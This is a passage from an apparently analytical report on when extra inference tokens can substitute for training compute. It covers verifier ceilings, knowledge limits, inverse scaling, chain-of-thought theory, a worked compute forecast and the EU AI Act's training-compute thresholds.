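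There is a case for including experiments, though, because they let a developer reach the same performance with less compute and so also substitute for inference. However, their results carry over to later models, so their full compute need not be weighed against a single model's inference.

Fast growth distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. In any one year, a company trains the models it will offer later and runs the ones it trained earlier. Suppose each model uses as much compute for inference as for training, each is used only in the year after training, and each year's models get three times the compute of the previous year's. Training will then take 75% of the company's compute every year, although each model's lifetime compute is split equally. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in compute spending at three times a year for OpenAI and four times for Anthropic, so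 this effect could be large. It may also explain part of the high R&D shares at MiniMax and Z.ai.

OpenAI and Anthropic also count inference differently. Both sell their models directly and through cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind the cloud sales, but OpenAI did not before 2026. Counting that compute for both companies would raise OpenAI's inference share above half.

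## Tasks on which extra tokens do not replace training

Extra tokens can replace training only if the system can recognise a right answer, the model already has the facts it needs, longer reasoning keeps improving the answer, and the model can write out its reasoning in steps. Much of the evidence for substitution comes from mathematics and programming, where these conditions often hold. Anyone applying an exchange rate to another task should first check that they hold there too. Some of the experiments below used models that are now two years old, and better tools and training have since eased some of the limits they found.

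### Recognising a right answer

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, the dataset from which MATH-500 is drawn, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers also tried choosing one answer from each set of samples by majority vote, by reward model score, or by a vote weighted by those scores. With a hundred times as many tokens, the accuracy of the method that gained most rose by less than one percentage point, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

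Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's chains of thought that had reached the right answer on GSM8K and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them. So the right answers in these collections weren't mostly luck, and a better verifier would have valid reasoning to detect. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports results for Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers. Given 4 to 64 samples from Llama-3.1-70B, Weaver chose the right answer on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems. But on GPQA it reached only about 43%, which was worse than asking one randomly chosen language model to judge the answers.

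Successful attempts are easier to pick out when programming problems come with tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. But the 56% score relied on the benchmark's own tests to pick out the successful attempts. For 11.3% of the problems, those tests gave different results when Brown and colleagues reran them on the same program.

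Sometimes a model produces no correct answer even when it generates many samples. All eight Pythia models scored zero on a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 samples, probably because their training data contained little code. On MATH, extra samples raised the score of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model from 0.27% to 57%, presumably in part because it could guess short numerical answers.

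### A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. If a single sample is right with probability p, the verifier accepts a sample with probability s = p + 0.05(1 − p). Iyengar's formula for the accuracy with k samples then becomes

accuracy = (p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

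The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't change with more samples. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as the number of samples k grows. The product of the two therefore can't exceed the first factor.

| Chance that one sample is right | Accuracy with 10 samples | Accuracy with 100 samples | Pass@100 | Ceiling |
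|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 10% | 55% | 69% | 100% | 69% |
| 1% | 8% | 17% | 63% | 17% |

In the last row, 100 samples contain on average one right answer and 99 wrong ones. The verifier accepts the right one and about five of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about one time in six. Raising this ceiling to 90% would require a verifier that accepts only about 0.1% of wrong answers.

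Less training usually means a lower p, and therefore a lower ceiling. If a well-trained model gets a question right in 75% of single attempts, a less-trained model that gets it right in 10% can't match it with this verifier, whatever the inference budget. Pass@k doesn't show this ceiling because it counts a question as solved if any of the k attempts is correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They let models resample HumanEval programs until one passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, then scored that program with HumanEval+, which has many more tests. Even with unlimited samples, several weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample. Using the ordinary tests for both steps would have hidden this gap, so checks of similar claims should score final answers with stricter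 tests than those used to select them.

They also asked how many programs a developer should sample if a faulty one does harm. They gave a correct program one point, subtracted up to eight points for a faulty program that passed the tests, and treated computation as free. The best number of samples was often below 10. For a weak model, it could be zero when the penalty for a faulty program was larger than the reward for a correct one.

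Iyengar repeated part of this work with 17 models, and the results are consistent with the earlier study, although they at first look like the opposite. The ordinary tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which simple tests miss more often, but they also make fewer of them. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10% (invented figures), 97% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be right, against 88% of Vicuna's. Because the verifier's error rate depends on the model, a developer who changes the model has to measure it again.

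Language models acting as judges can accept far more than 5% of wrong answers. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge from a group of eight accepted 51% of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised this to 53%, because most of the judges accepted the same wrong answers. On GPQA, where their mistakes overlapped less, using nine verdicts instead of one improved results by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples. These judges were evaluating answers from a 2024 model, so newer judges may well be more accurate. A proof checker has no such limit, because it accepts only valid proofs.

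### Facts that the model never learned

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday by generating more reasoning tokens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without search. For most of them, longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy.

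Extra tokens helped somewhat when models started from a low token limit or effort setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved by more than six percentage points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the lower limit often cut off their reasoning. Doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens added nothing. On questions that combine several facts, GPT-5 gained a few points when its reasoning effort rose from low to medium and none from medium to high.

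Longer reasoning often led to more wrong answers. When GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, the share of SimpleQA questions it answered wrongly rose by over 15 percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b the increase was 25 points, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, and invented details to support that date. Two other models made fewer errors with longer reasoning, but mostly because they declined to answer more often.

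Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with information theory. Let I be the information, in bits, that the trained model contains about the answer to a question with m equally likely answers. No procedure that only queries the model can extract more than I, and a standard inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

accuracy ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ m

For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. If the model has no information about the date, its accuracy can't exceed 12%, however many chains it generates. This bound is loose, since a blind guess is right only 0.3% of the time, but it doesn't depend on the model's size or release year. Further training helps only if the data includes the date, so repeating text that omits it won't help.

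Extra test-time compute can help with factual questions when the model can search, because search brings in information from outside the model. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a search tool on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find facts. With more test-time compute, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. Running a task with and without search is a good way to check whether missing facts are limiting the model.

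### When accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to elicit this effect. In the simplest task, the prompt tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits it has, to which the correct answer is always 2.

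The researchers varied the length of reasoning either by asking for a particular budget or by collecting five answers to each question without setting a budget and ranking them by length. With both methods, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew. The model tended to use everything in the prompt, including the distractions. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only when answers were ranked by length.

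In another task, the models predicted students' grades. With longer reasoning, several moved from sensible assumptions to features that sounded relevant but weren't. A few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this. The models showed no such decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K. They all date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may resist these particular distractions. Some models still score lower at higher effort in 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on CaveBench, though its answers there were only 10% longer.

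R1's result shows that the method of comparison matters, because a model may write a long answer when it is already struggling with the problem. Studies that sort answers by length have the same weakness. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate on AIME 2024 the longer its responses were, and concludes that the extra computation was largely unproductive. But harder problems also lead to longer responses, so this correlation alone can't support the conclusion.

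*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) separates the two effects. Suppose four chains of thought are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, one of the remaining two is right, so accuracy among unfinished chains falls from 75% to 50% without any answer getting worse. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues paused each chain every 512 tokens, had a copy of it answer immediately, and let the original continue. The table divides the change in accuracy between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens into its two parts, in percentage points.

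| Model and test | Change among unfinished chains | Due to changed answers | Due to chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MATH-500 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every row, the chains that kept running improved. The evidence is weaker for longer chains. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, the 1.5B model's answers improved by 7.9 points, but the error range of −4.4 to +21.8 includes zero.

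Models sometimes abandon a right answer. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which the 1.5B model had the right answer, and generated four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points. When the researchers inserted a statement that a wrong answer was correct, only 32% of immediate answers were right, but 94% of the continuations still ended with the right answer.

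So there was little accuracy to gain by stopping earlier. Even a rule that used the right answers to stop each chain at its best point would have raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 for the 7B one, while saving 39% of the tokens. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) gives larger figures for six models, whose final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak. The models and benchmarks differ, and taking the highest of several noisy measurements as the peak exaggerates the loss. Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematical problems and models with up to 8 billion parameters, so their result doesn't rule out Gema and colleagues' findings on prompts with distractions.

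Much reasoning text may not improve accuracy. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, found twice as many words such as "wait" and "however" in one 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers as in its right ones. This is only a correlation, but when they blocked these words, accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. A less-trained model that uses 5,000 tokens to match a better one may therefore need fewer with better control of its reasoning, and the measured exchange rate would then overstate how many tokens it takes to replace training.

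Better training can also make extra tokens useful, so that training and test-time compute complement each other. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio model whose accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the quality of the reasoning, longer reasoning improved accuracy, up to a peak of 77.1% at only 35–40 tokens.

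To test the effect of answer length, researchers can run the same questions at several token budgets and score every question at each budget, including those the model finishes early. Sorting one set of answers by length doesn't test this effect.

### What a written chain lets a model compute

A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, 64 in OLMo-2-32B, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. A model can still add many numbers because it can do much of the work in parallel. Following five cups through a long series of shuffles is harder because the effect of each shuffle depends on where the previous one left the cups. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle, the next pass can start from that order, and every written step adds another run through all the layers.

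Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain of thought adds to what transformers can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the chain adds little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, transformers can solve sequential problems that are believed to be impossible for them otherwise. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result for a polynomial number of steps, which lets transformers solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

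*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Roughly, each token records the output of one gate, and later forward passes read it. In experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as combining many permutations (the cup problem) and repeated squaring, especially for models with few layers.

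These theorems prove that suitable parameters exist but don't guarantee that training will find them, and a model still has to learn how to carry out each step. A chain of thought also adds no knowledge, because it is computed from the prompt and the parameters. It can't determine a stranger's birthday, for example, unless the prompt includes the information or the model learned it in training.

Long chains also need very reliable steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never catches its mistakes, a chain of 100 steps is right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it is right 90% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy first rose with length and then fell as such errors built up, and the best length was shorter for more capable models. The paper proposes handing this kind of work to tools. A model that can write a short program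 for the cup problem doesn't have to track the cups itself, and the program stays accurate however many shuffles there are.

Some tasks have few intermediate steps to write out. In *When to Think and When to Look*, reasoning helped most in calculation-heavy subjects such as physics and engineering, particularly in smaller models. It gave no consistent benefit in history, literature and art, where questions depended more on recognition. On one question, a 32-billion-parameter model failed in all ten attempts with reasoning, while the version without reasoning answered correctly with a single token.

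### Reasoning without written steps

Pretraining also improves what a model can work out before it writes anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity in the base model, the model that pretraining produces, improves reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. It equals e raised to the power of the loss, so training that lowers the loss also lowers perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and what those models can do without written reasoning after fine-tuning.

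This ability matters most when an answer has to begin immediately, or when each step of a longer chain is difficult. A model that can multiply 17 by 24 in one pass doesn't need to write out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 first, which may be one reason the larger models in OckBench wrote shorter answers. A less-trained model can often make up the difference by writing the smaller steps, but not when a difficult part, such as recognising a painter's style, can't be divided into smaller ones.

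## Using the exchange rate in forecasts and compute thresholds

A forecaster can use the exchange rate to estimate what a model could do if it generated more tokens than usual, and how many tasks a developer has enough compute to run that way. The European Union uses training compute to decide which models need the closest oversight, but a model below the threshold might use extra inference compute to perform like one above it.

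### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer trains a model on 40,000 H100s for 90 days, with an average utilisation of 33% including downtime. Each chip peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the run takes about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. If the developer uses 100 training tokens per active parameter, the model has about 410 billion active parameters and 41 trillion training tokens. Generating each token takes 2n = 8.2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs.

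The developer is considering letting the model write 50,000 tokens per answer instead of its usual 5,000, a tenfold increase in inference compute. By most published estimates, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes 10 to 30 times the inference compute, so this increase is worth about 5 to 10 times the training compute. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord counts each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining, which also gives a factor of 5.

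This conversion holds only over the range that researchers have measured. For answers that are hard to check, Villalobos and Atkinson put the end of that range at about 28 times the inference compute, which replaced a tenfold increase in training compute. Even if the developer in this example allowed a thousand times as many tokens, the forecaster should credit the model with no more than about ten times its training compute. On tasks that depend on facts the model never learned, the forecaster should give almost no extra credit.

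After training, the developer uses the same chips to answer questions. If the chips reach 10% of their peak speed when generating text, they produce about 4.8 million tokens per second. The table compares longer answers with a larger training run that keeps the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

| Plan | Performs like a training run of | FLOPs per token | Tokens per answer | Answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
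| Ordinary answers | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 8.2 × 10¹¹ | 5,000 | 84 million |
| Ten times the tokens | 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 8.2 × 10¹¹ | 50,000 | 8.4 million |
| Ten times the training compute | 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹² | 5,000 | 26 million |

The longer answers reduce the number of tasks tenfold. The larger training run also reduces it, by about a factor of three, because the resulting model has more parameters. Ord leaves out this effect of model size when he estimates that a developer who scales inference a hundredfold could deploy a new model on only 1% as many tasks as one who scaled pretraining instead. By his rule, a hundredfold increase in inference replaces about a 25-fold increase in pretraining. A model with that much more pretraining would have about five times the parameters, so the figure is about 5% if both developers have the same chips. It would be lower if the developer who scaled pretraining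 had bought more chips for the larger run.

The number of copies depends on how fast each one generates tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the chips could run about 97,000 copies at once. Generating ten times as many tokens in a single chain wouldn't change that number, but each task would take 17 minutes instead of less than two. Generating ten parallel samples per task would hardly change the original time per task, but the developer could work on only 9,700 tasks at a time.

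At the favourable end of the exchange rate, longer answers would also use less total compute than the larger training run for more than ten years. The larger run takes 9 × 10²⁶ extra FLOPs and saves 2.8 × 10¹⁶ on each answer, so the totals are equal after 32 billion answers, at a rate of 8.4 million a day.

The most uncertain input is the 10% utilisation, and doubling it doubles every number in the last column. Using 25 training tokens per parameter instead of 100 would halve those numbers, because the model would have twice as many parameters. If each answer is one long chain, the 8.4 million is closer to a maximum than a central estimate, since 2nw leaves out attention and reading the cache.

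### Does the extra cost per answer last?

Ord argues that the cost of extra tokens will remain a burden because reinforcement learning, the main alternative, needs far more compute for the same gain. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots AIME accuracy against reinforcement learning compute and the other plots it against inference compute, both with compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord reads each as covering about a factor of 100.

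Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning added roughly half as much accuracy per order of magnitude of compute, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

The result is sensitive to the slopes because their ratio is in the exponent. The rounded percentages give a ratio of 0.55 and a factor of about 4,300, while a ratio of 0.4 would give a factor of 100,000.

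Ord also checked the pattern against later models. In a chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased by four orders of magnitude, which fits his estimate well. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. On two benchmarks, o3 likewise needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, though he only infers that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3.

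Until 2025, the poor return hardly mattered because reinforcement learning used so little compute to begin with. Ord estimates that it added about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, while their best results took about 30 times as many tokens. He points out that this multiple applies to every use, so it "can't be made up in volume". But xAI indicated in July 2025 that its Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

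Ord estimates how much more inference or reinforcement learning would match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He takes 1,000 times the inference as equivalent, and therefore 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning. The conversion from pretraining to inference uses an exchange rate of 1.5. At the rate of 1.2 that Jones measured in Hex, the same reasoning gives about 250 times the inference and 63,000 times the reinforcement learning. Even a 63,000-fold increase would be far out of reach for a developer that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

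Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this argument. If a model can already solve a task by generating more tokens, adding inference often takes less compute than adding reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also let a model solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before, but it does so largely by teaching the model to use longer outputs, which take more compute on every use.

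Epoch AI disputes the 10,000 figure because it rests on a few points in charts without numbers on one axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a much smaller scale. If OpenAI's slope doubled, reinforcement learning would need about the same increase in compute as inference for the same gain. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to optimise reinforcement learning for o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the training cost. Models have kept improving since Ord wrote, but developers publish too little about their reinforcement learning for outsiders to check whether his ratio still holds.

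Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but each token was more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about three. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, the low end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year.

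The savings come from training small models on the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, generating text more efficiently, and using cheaper chips. Epoch AI gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it. Two years later, it would cost $500 at the fastest rate and $2,000 at the slowest.

Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow. Models below some size may never become capable agents, however well developers train them. Small models trained on the outputs of larger ones also tend to be more brittle. They do better on benchmarks than in other use, so benchmark results may exaggerate the savings.

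In the worked forecast, if costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the 50,000-token answers would cost what ordinary answers cost now in 12 to 17 months. This rate already includes cheaper chips, so a forecaster shouldn't add a separate allowance for them. Part of the fall comes from overtraining small models, which raises the cost of training.

Both arguments can be right, because Ord focuses mostly on the newest capabilities and Epoch AI on those that already exist. If developers keep using longer reasoning to reach new capabilities, the most advanced work could stay expensive while each older capability becomes cheap. Ord's estimate is more useful for forecasting how widely developers can deploy a new capability in its first months, and Epoch AI's for the years after that. Ord's broader claim that increasing compute will drive less progress than before depends on whether reinforcement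 learning has become more efficient, so falling costs don't settle it.

### How the European Union counts training compute

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses training compute because regulators can estimate it before anyone has tested a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for this approach more generally because training compute correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

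The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two thresholds:

- **10²³ FLOPs.** Above this level, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The number is only a guide. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10²⁴ FLOPs to train.
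- **10²⁵ FLOPs.** The Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model above this level is among the most advanced and poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider can try to show that the presumption is wrong for its model.

Providers may estimate their compute in either of two ways. One, the architecture-based method, uses 6nt for large dense models. In the Commission's first example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs, just below the lower threshold. In another example, a model processes 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission counts every pass, for a total of 10 trillion tokens.

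The hardware-based method estimates compute from chip-hours and utilisation instead. One of the Commission's examples is an image model trained for 200,000 A100 chip-hours. With a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this gives 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. At 40% utilisation, which is closer to what many developers report, the total would be 8.6 × 10²² FLOPs, and the model would fall below the threshold.

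Each estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, and the provider must document its assumptions. That margin would cover the 25% gap between the counts for Gopher, but not the nearly twofold error in an outsider's estimate for EngGPT2.

For the lower threshold, providers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the higher one, they must count nearly everything that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment, with some exceptions:

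| Counts towards 10²⁵ | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training every model whose weights the provider merges into the final one | Training the larger model that a smaller one learns from |
| | Training reward models |
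| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| | Recomputing activations to save memory |

Under the rule on synthetic data, some inference compute counts toward the total. Suppose a provider trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. One trillion of those tokens are the best tenth of 10 trillion that an earlier model of the same size generated. By 2nw, generating all 10 trillion took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. If the provider counted only the text it kept, the total would be 9.2 × 10²⁴. With a margin of 30%, though, an acceptable estimate could be from 8.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵.

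Providers should estimate their training compute before the large pretraining run starts. If they expect to exceed 10²⁵ FLOPs, they must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists later deadlines for high-risk systems and several other changes, but no change to the compute thresholds.

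The Commission has a duty to adjust the 10²⁵ threshold as technology changes. An internal note listed a review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to pass the limit.

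### Whether inference weakens the thresholds

Ord argued in February 2025 that extra inference at deployment could make this approach fail. His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs that uses 10,000 times the usual inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. A user could do this for a few important tasks even if doing it for every task were far too expensive.

The example goes well beyond the measured range. By Ord's rule, the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates give about 10²⁶ for tasks whose answers are easy to check and 10²⁵ for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Ord acknowledges that many methods stop helping long before 10,000 times the inference, but he expected developers to raise those limits. He notes that o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on a reasoning benchmark without reaching a plateau,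 though that comparison also includes the effect of o3's additional training. His argument doesn't depend on the higher estimates, because even the lowest puts his example at the European threshold.

The counting rules don't close this gap, because they exclude the compute that users spend after deployment. A modest amount of training can also make a model much better at using inference. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. By Ord's estimate, the reinforcement learning that made the first reasoning models possible took about 1%.

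If the threshold included deployment compute, the same model could be above the limit for one user and below it for another, so regulators would have to monitor uses instead of models. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOPs, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. He admits this would make the rules more complicated and less clear.

Heavy inference would also reduce some risks. A thief who stole the weights of a model that relies on it would still have to pay for the inference, as would anyone who downloaded an open model. The first systems to match human workers might initially cost more than the workers, which would give researchers time to study them before they spread, though that time could be short if Epoch AI is right about falling costs.

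Ord's second concern is that developers could use inference during training. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program. The network chose moves with the help of a look-ahead search. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search found, used the improved network in a new search, and repeated the cycle over 29 million games. After training, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional player, and 5,185 with search, far above the best humans.

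If this worked for language models, a developer could use long reasoning to improve the answers a model gives in a single short pass, and users wouldn't need the extra tokens. Ord accepts that the compute would exceed the European threshold and that the law would eventually apply. But he worries that oversight would start only at deployment, so a company could improve its internal models through many cycles without anyone outside the company knowing.

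The Commission's guidelines, published five months later, partly address this. Providers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and must notify the Commission before training is complete if they expect to pass 10²⁵ FLOPs. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model inside the company doesn't always exempt it. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a product or service for others, or if its use affects people's rights. But the Act excludes models used only for research and development before their release, so a model used only to help train its successor may still escape oversight.

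The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOPs as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities or impact, which allows it to cover models that become powerful through inference. This requires evidence of what the model can do with a large inference budget, because an evaluation at the default setting could miss those capabilities.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) accept that test-time compute and synthetic data have weakened the link between pretraining compute and capability. They still consider training compute the best measure available before deployment, but recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of a fixed level of capability. Test-time compute affects a ranking less than it affects a fixed level, because the developers with the largest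 training runs can use long reasoning too. Ruiloba Portilla likewise concluded in August 2026 that training compute thresholds remain viable.

To cover only 10 to 20 models, the Commission would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOPs, a model trained with just over 10²⁵ would no longer be covered automatically, yet with 10 to 30 times the inference compute, that model might match one trained with 10²⁶. The Commission will therefore have to rely more on designating individual models as it raises the threshold.
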